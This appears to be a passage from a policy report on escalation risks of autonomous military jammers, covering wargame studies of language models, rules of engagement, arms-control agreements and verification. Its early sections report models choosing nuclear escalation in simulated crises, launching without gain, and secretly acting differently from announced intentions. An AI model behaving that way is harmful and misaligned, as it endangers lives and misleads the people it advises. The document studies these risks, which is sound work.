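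In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play a 14-day crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the design. In each game, one model played eight invented countries, which chose from 27 actions ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and the team ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated, with no predictable pattern. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained with human ratings of model answers.

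Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, in which a new automatic weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. The human comparison makes the 2024 study unusually valuable, because it is needed to tell whether a model is more aggressive than the people it would advise. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to what current models would do.

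### How settings and prompts change the result

Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether users without technical skills could reduce escalation. They changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, or added a short instruction. Each row below averages ten games:

| Change | Average escalation score per country | Reduction |
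|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to balance objectives against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The instruction to consider de-escalation reduced nuclear actions from about six in ten games to none, but ten games are too few to rule out rare disasters. Applying the method used for the jammer's error rate to ten games without a nuclear action shows, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of one is below about 26% per game. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

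A short instruction can also make a model more aggressive. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models for the final move in a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. In one version, their side was certain to win anyway, so a launch gained nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write all analysis in English raised the launch rate for the English prompt to 93%. When "Japanese" replaced "English" in that instruction, the rate was 37%. Four other models launched in at least 83% of runs, whatever the language or scenario.

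### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Payne based the 30 available actions on Kahn's escalation ladder and scored them from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

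At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when losing. Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2's highest score in each game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

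Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, used single questions instead of a long game, which gave them a much larger sample. They asked eight models each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. The questions on escalation offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers to these questions were a nuclear threat or nuclear use, but actual use stayed below 2% for every model. Averaged across models, the combined share of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

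The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked once would not know whether the model would answer differently if asked again. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so it is unclear whether experts would be more consistent.

The cause of the escalation is disputed. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states played by AI models. The states avoided war, even after the designers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the designers told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that the objectives written into a game may cause the escalation more than any tendency in the models.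 They present this as a hypothesis to test because they ran each case only a few times and let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

### Why the scores don't compare

Each team measured something different:

| Study | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues; Elbaum and Panter | Points for each action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation |
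| Payne | Position on a ladder from −95 to 1,000 |
| Jensen and colleagues | Share of answers that choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use |
| Touchent | Share of runs that end in a nuclear launch |
| Drinkall | Attacks on civilian and dual-use targets, and tolerance of simulated civilian casualties |

In 90 simulated conflicts, Drinkall found that LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. This measures violations of the law of war rather than escalation in the usual sense. A model could strike civilian targets without widening the conflict, and it could also widen the conflict while attacking only lawful targets.

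The point values are also judgments. If an analyst adds up points on the scale from −2 to 60, thirty peace initiatives cancel out one nuclear strike. On Payne's ladder, threatening a strategic nuclear strike scores 850 and using tactical nuclear weapons starts at 450. A model that only made the threat would therefore score above the threshold for tactical use.

GPT-5.2 was tested in three of these studies. In Jensen and colleagues' study, it chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. In Payne's games, it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use 17% of the time without a deadline and every time with one. In Touchent's board game, it launched in every English run. No single figure can measure how warlike the model is, because the result depends on whether the opponent can retaliate, what counts as winning and which options are available.

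Results from different model versions are also hard to compare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' test, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 97% of Touchent's English runs when its side was losing. Both the version and the game changed, so it is unclear which caused the difference.

Repeating an experiment doesn't remove a bias that affects every run. League and Dawson compare this bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes every weighing wrong by the same amount. A thousand runs of one model give a precise measure of how it behaves in that game, but researchers need an outside standard, such as human play, to find the bias.

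### What carries over to electronic warfare

Almost none of this evidence concerns the software inside a jammer. The language models advised leaders or played states, and they worked from written descriptions of a crisis, not radio signals. A model's rate of nuclear launches therefore gives no information about how often a jammer would mistake a warning radar for a drone.

The experiments are more relevant to the people and software that would interpret the jamming. If the neighbour's staff asked a language model what sudden noise on a border radar meant, the answer might depend on how they worded the question or change if they asked again. Most of the studies also limited the models to a fixed list of options. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs left out requests for more information and private messages to the other side, which are probably the two most useful responses to unexplained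 jamming.

One feature of Payne's games closely resembles a misdirected transmission. The game occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only that model was told it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. If people behave similarly, an accidental transmission would be most dangerous when the base has already raised its alert or made threats. Two cases involving one model are weak evidence for this, but a game with human players could test it.

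The methods used in wargames and simulations apply to electronic warfare better than the results do. Engineers testing a jammer that chooses its own techniques can also repeat each trial and vary details that shouldn't matter.

### A wargame for the example jammer

No published experiment compares human reactions to jammers with different degrees of autonomy. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) set a partial precedent in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, to find out how well the vehicles would fight. A similar game could test whether the operator-approved, supervised and field-learning versions of the example jammer lead to different reactions across the border.

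Each game would have two teams of three people in separate rooms. The base team would have a commander, an operator and a policy adviser, and the neighbour's team would have a radar officer, a regional commander and a political leader. The neighbour's players should know its forces well and preferably come from the region. CSIS also recommends including more players from outside the United States. The organisers would randomly assign one version of the jammer to each game, without telling the neighbour's team which one.

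At the assumed rate of one error in 10,000 classifications, the jammer would jam a protected signal about once in 50 days. Most games would pass without a mistake, so the organisers should script one. During a drone attack on the base, the classifier labels the neighbour's air-defence radar as a drone's control link, at the same moment in every game. In the operator-approved version, the operator can still prevent the transmission. In the other two versions, jamming starts at once. The field-learning software also stores the radar as a target, so it jams the radar again in the next round unless the base team has corrected the model.

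The operator's console has to run in real time. If one turn represented an hour, the game would not capture the 5 seconds that the operator needs to stop the jammer, and much of the difference between the versions would be lost. The commanders and political leaders could still decide in longer turns.

Before the first game, the organisers should decide which outcomes to measure. The main one could be whether the neighbour puts its missile batteries on alert, or takes any stronger military step, within an hour of game time. They should also record how long the radar was jammed, whether the neighbour thought the jamming was deliberate, whether either side contacted the other, and how many drones reached the base. The referees who score the games should not know which version each base had.

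The sample would have to be much larger than usual for wargames. Suppose the neighbour alerts its missiles in 30% of games with the operator-approved version and 60% with the supervised one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the organisers would need about 42 games with each version. Three versions would require 126 games and 756 players. With ten games per version, the organisers could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 20% against 80%.

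The organisers would need fewer players if each team played all three versions, but a team that had already seen one accident would expect another and probably react more calmly. It would be better to keep the games short, recruit players from staff colleges, and run a smaller number of games with senior officials to check whether they behave differently. Language models could play a few hundred trial games beforehand to expose unclear rules, but their results should not count towards the 126. Both human teams should also receive the same written objectives in every game, because League and Dawson's experience suggests that changing the objectives could matter more than changing the jammer.

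The result would show how people react after a mistake, but the programme would still need the classifier's error rate to know how often such mistakes would happen. The programme should also decide in advance how it will act on the result. For example, it could commit to requiring approval for every transmission towards the border if the supervised version leads to clearly more missile alerts.

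## Setting escalation limits in orders and agreements

If wargames showed that transmissions towards the border alarm the neighbour most, the programme would have to turn that finding into a rule. A force can put the rule into its own orders within days, but the neighbour can't read those orders. An agreement with the neighbour takes far longer to reach, and it reassures each side only if that side can tell whether the other is complying.

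### Rules of engagement and the authority to jam

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and how a unit may use force. They are often stricter than the law, because a government may have political reasons to forbid something lawful. Under the standing US rules, commanders may use any lawful weapon for their mission unless a higher authority has restricted it. Some other forces allow only what their rules expressly permit. If the rules don't mention jamming across a border, an American commander may assume it is allowed, while an ally at the same base assumes it is forbidden.

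The US rules always leave commanders the right and duty to defend their units against a hostile act or a clear threat of one. A classifier can't determine whether a drone poses such a threat, because it can recognise the drone's control link but can't detect whether the drone is carrying a bomb or has strayed from a farm. Orders for the example jammer should therefore state which drones an operator may treat as threats, for instance any unidentified drone that comes within 2 km and keeps approaching.

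In US joint operations, authority over electronic attack starts with the joint force commander, who can keep or delegate it. Whoever holds it can order jammers to stop. Forces centralised this authority mainly because careless jamming disrupts friendly radios and intelligence gathering, but a commander can also use it to limit escalation.

As a crisis worsens, the commander can withhold the authority to approve jamming entirely or narrow it by target, direction, power or time. A base commander who could normally approve jamming in every direction might lose that authority for the sector facing the border. The order works best if engineers can program it into the jammer as a fixed limit, because an operator under attack may forget a restriction that arrived an hour ago.

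### Checkpoints for the example jammer

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University propose "mandatory human-in-the-loop checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds" and decision logs that auditors can examine. They argue that risk rises when people stop engaging with a system's decisions, not simply when the system has more autonomy. In their model, high-risk situations call for more human involvement, but urgent ones can justify more autonomy with safeguards.

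A drone raid during a border crisis is both high-risk and urgent, and the proposal doesn't settle which principle should win. It also names no thresholds and reports no trials. The table below is one way to apply it to the example jammer, with illustrative figures:

| | Peacetime | Crisis | Open conflict with the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Unidentified drones within 5 km | Unidentified drones within 2 km; towards the border, only within 1 km and at 1/256 of full power | Hostile drones in any direction; radars only under a separate order |
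| Who approves | Operator, for each drone | Operator, for each drone; regional commander for anything more towards the border | Base commander, for a mission of up to six hours; national leaders for any radar that may serve nuclear warning |
| If contact with headquarters fails | Move to the crisis limits | Keep the crisis limits | Base commander may renew missions against drones, but not against radars |

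If the operator's own link to the jammer fails, the jammer stops transmitting in all three situations.

The limits are strictest in a crisis, when sudden noise can look to the neighbour like the start of a strike, as the Bayesian example showed. In peacetime the neighbour will probably take the same noise for a fault, and in open conflict it already knows it is under attack. The power limit still lets the base defend itself at close range, because if full power disrupts a drone at 20 km, 1/256 of that power disrupts one at 1.25 km.

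Someone also has to decide when a crisis has begun, and the neighbour may think it began earlier. It would be safer to let the base commander impose the crisis limits at any time, and to have them take effect automatically after certain events, such as a shot across the border. Only headquarters should be able to relax them.

In open conflict, the limits on drone defence can't tighten when a base loses contact with headquarters, because the enemy could then weaken the jammer just by cutting the base's communications.

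### What it costs to wait for approval

Suppose the base detects a drone 3 km away, flying at 20 metres a second, so that it will arrive in 150 seconds. If an operator takes 5 seconds to approve jamming, the drone comes 100 metres closer. Before the air ambulance crash in New Mexico, a controller's request to stop the jamming took nearly four minutes to reach the military. If a request for permission to jam took that long, the drone would hit the base before headquarters received the request. Requiring approval from a distant headquarters therefore amounts to a ban on jamming, and the base needs another defence for cases where that approval is required.

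A simple comparison shows when waiting for the operator is worthwhile. Let q be the probability that an alert is a real drone, D the harm if a drone gets through, and H the harm from jamming the wrong signal. If waiting always lets the drone through but also catches every mistake, transmitting at once has the lower expected cost when

q × D > (1 − q) × H.

On the quiet day described earlier, two of every three drone alerts were false, so q is 1/3. Transmitting at once is better only if a missed drone would do more than twice the harm of a mistaken transmission. In a raid where 49 of 50 alerts are real, transmitting at once is better unless a mistaken transmission would do at least 49 times the harm of a missed drone.

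Jamming a nuclear-armed neighbour's warning radar might well be 49 times worse, but an operator with a few seconds to decide and a wrong label on the screen is unlikely to prevent it. Barring jamming on the radar's frequencies in advance takes none of the operator's time.

### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

The best-documented agreement of this kind is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the late 1960s, their warships had bumped each other, and aircraft of both sides had made threatening passes. The two governments promised to avoid collisions, not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and to meet every year to review problems.

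*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) lists the agreement's main provisions, and none concerns radio interference. The closest requires notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions at sea that endanger navigation or aircraft in flight. This could cover a planned GPS-jamming exercise, but not a jammer's mistake. The agreement also doesn't apply to land bases.

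Some evidence suggests the IncSea agreement worked. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes a test of the agreement in April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States complained of six violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, and two more incidents followed. The US Navy considered postponing the annual review, but sent its delegation to Moscow after a legal adviser argued that the review was the proper place to seek redress. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman reported that patterns of Soviet harassment stopped once the Americans raised them at these meetings. The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

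Lehman was not a neutral judge, and nobody knows how many incidents would have happened without the agreement. But the changes in behaviour on both sides are more convincing than a general claim of success. Those changes depended on repeated meetings between naval officers who knew the equipment, and a base and its neighbour could hold similar meetings.

Dangerous behaviour continued under the agreement. In April 2016 a Russian jet flew within an estimated 30 feet of the USS Donald Cook, and two months later the two countries reaffirmed the pact (Stars and Stripes, 2016). They held their annual consultation in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). High-level military contact stopped later that year, and the two sides did not agree to restore it until February 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's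 *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026).

### The 1989 clause on command and control networks

The US–Soviet *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1990) covers electronic interference. It commits each side to take measures to prevent four activities near the other's forces in peacetime, including "interfering with command and control networks" when this is done "in a manner which could cause harm to personnel or damage to equipment".

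Forces that detect such interference may inform the side they suspect. If that side finds that it is the cause, it must act quickly to stop the interference. The agreement also sets radio channels for these messages. Ground units use 44 MHz, with 46.5 MHz as an alternative, or a shortwave channel. A jammer that covers 30 to 6,000 MHz could block both 44 and 46.5 MHz and prevent the neighbour's complaint from getting through on them. A base bound by the agreement should therefore put both frequencies on its taboo list.

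The clause may not cover the example jammer's worst mistake. The agreement defines command and control networks as systems that transmit signals and information for controlling forces. A warning radar gathers information instead, so jamming it may fall outside the clause. Jamming the data link from the radar to its headquarters would probably fall within it. Possible harm to people or equipment is also hard to establish if the only effect is that the radar is blind for a few seconds.

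The clause may restrict ordinary use of the jammer more. A military drone is equipment, and its control link is a system for controlling it. If the jammer brought down a neighbour's surveillance drone in peacetime, the neighbour could argue that the base had done what the agreement is meant to prevent. The base would have to rely on self-defence, which the agreement does not affect.

The Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd* reports that officials described the pact at its signing as covering only unintentional acts. The pact's text applies that limit to border crossings but not to interference. Interference caused by a classifier's mistake would be covered under either reading.

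The agreement was still in force in January 2020, as were the 1972 pact and several others, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. A search in December 2026 found no later statement of its status and no published case of anyone using the interference clause to stop jamming. Either side can leave the agreement with six months' notice. Canada, Greece and the Czech Republic have similar agreements with Russia, but most pairs of rivals have none.

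A 1971 US–Soviet agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war deals with warning radars more directly. It requires the two countries to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with missile warning systems or related communications, if this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement doesn't ban interference, but it gives a worried government a reason to ask before it acts. Russia Matters also lists it as in force in 2020.

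The Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, allows a state to ask another to explain unusual military activity and gives the other up to 48 hours to reply. Although that is quick for diplomacy, it is too slow to help a radar crew that has only minutes to decide.

### Satellites and the radio rules

Arms control treaties have protected some satellites from interference since 1972. Under Article X of New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", mainly the satellites that check compliance. That promise ended when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. AFP's *US, Russia agree to reestablish high-level military-to-military dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed that day to restore military dialogue. A 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear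 tests appears to remain in force and has a similar clause, but that clause protects only the means of checking for those tests.

It is hard to tell how well these bans worked. Both sides relied on satellites to count missiles for decades, which suggests that they mostly didn't interfere with each other's satellites. But each side also had reason to fear retaliation, so the bans may not have been what restrained them. The bans never protected GPS, because satellite navigation isn't a means of verifying a treaty.

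The international radio rules cover far more signals. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) bars stations from causing harmful interference to other countries' services, but its military exception requires forces to prevent such interference only as far as possible. A base commander could argue that drone defence made the interference unavoidable.

These rules are in force almost everywhere, and they work well when the interference is accidental and both governments want to fix it. They have done much less to stop deliberate jamming. North Korea has jammed South Korea's satellite navigation despite being a member of the ITU. In 2024 an ITU board asked Russia to stop interference with European satellites, but the ITU can't punish a state that refuses.

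### Declarations and summits on military AI

Newer measures address AI rather than interference. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. In a paper for the UN weapons talks, the United States describes the declaration's ten measures as applying to the full range of military uses of AI. They would therefore cover the example jammer whether or not it is lethal.

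The declaration's ten measures include legal reviews, testing, clearly defined uses and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. A state could follow all ten without telling its neighbour anything about a jammer on their border. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for inspections, and its place in current US policy is unclear.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have included more countries but produced similar promises. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states supported a "Blueprint for Action". In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not sign. No public evidence shows that either the summits or the declaration has prevented an incident, and such evidence would be hard to collect.

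Some governments have also promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in November 2024. These commitments rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but a president making the decision can still be misled by bad information, such as from a jammed radar.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

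The UN talks could produce stronger rules. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

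NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A majority wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. The expert group doing the work can still recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews. However, it works by consensus, so either country could block one.

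The group starts from a text it adopted on 4 September 2026. Whether that text covers a jammer depends mainly on its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, defines this as any set of weapons and "technological components" that work as a single system to find, choose and engage targets without human intervention.

That wording does not require the target to die, so a lawyer could argue that a jammer is a weapon and that jamming a drone engages it. But a jammer that only jams is probably outside the definition, because the word "lethal" is in the name and the treaty concerns weapons that injure excessively or indiscriminately. The chair's summary of the final text, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, mentions human control, risk reduction and accountability, but not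 electronic warfare. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late deletions and changes, so the final definition could differ from the draft.

The answer changes if the jammer is part of a larger weapon. Suppose its classifier passes a drone's position to a gun that fires automatically. The classifier is then one of the "technological components" of a lethal system, and the rules would apply to the combination. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a July draft that would require such systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The field-learning version would have trouble meeting that standard. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

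The ICRC also wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and gives military radars as an example. This would protect civilians, since a radar is much less likely than a bus to turn out to be civilian. But it would not help prevent escalation, because a neighbour's warning radar would remain a permitted target.

Jamming also affects these talks because it can cut a drone off from its pilot. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously* that human control then depends entirely on the instructions given before launch. A base that jams drones therefore gives its opponents a reason to build drones that choose their own targets.

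### Why software is hard to verify

Even a binding agreement would need a way to detect cheating. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI with nuclear missiles in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do, and methods for interpreting neural networks aren't yet good enough to persuade all experts.

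The example jammer has the same problem, because its operator-approved and supervised versions could have identical hardware and differ only in one software setting. The base could change that setting a few hours after an inspector checked it. The base would also be reluctant to hand over its classifier, because the neighbour could search for signals that fool it.

If a jammer responds to a new signal within 0.1 seconds, no person approved that particular transmission. But a slow response doesn't show that someone did, because engineers can program a delay.

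Agreements are easier to verify if they limit the signals transmitted. Two neighbouring countries could set a maximum signal strength at the border for each band, including the bands that warning radars use, and place receivers on both sides. Either country could then detect a violation without inspecting the other's software. A fixed limit would also settle what counts as "weak" jamming. Receivers at several points could help show whether a signal came from the base or from someone trying to provoke a fight.

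Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for formal arms control on AI, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits on weapons. The base could send the neighbour an hourly digital fingerprint of the jammer's transmission log. After an incident, it could release the relevant log, and the neighbour could check that nobody had altered it since the fingerprint arrived. This wouldn't prove that the log was accurate to begin with, but the neighbour could compare the log with its own receivers' recordings.
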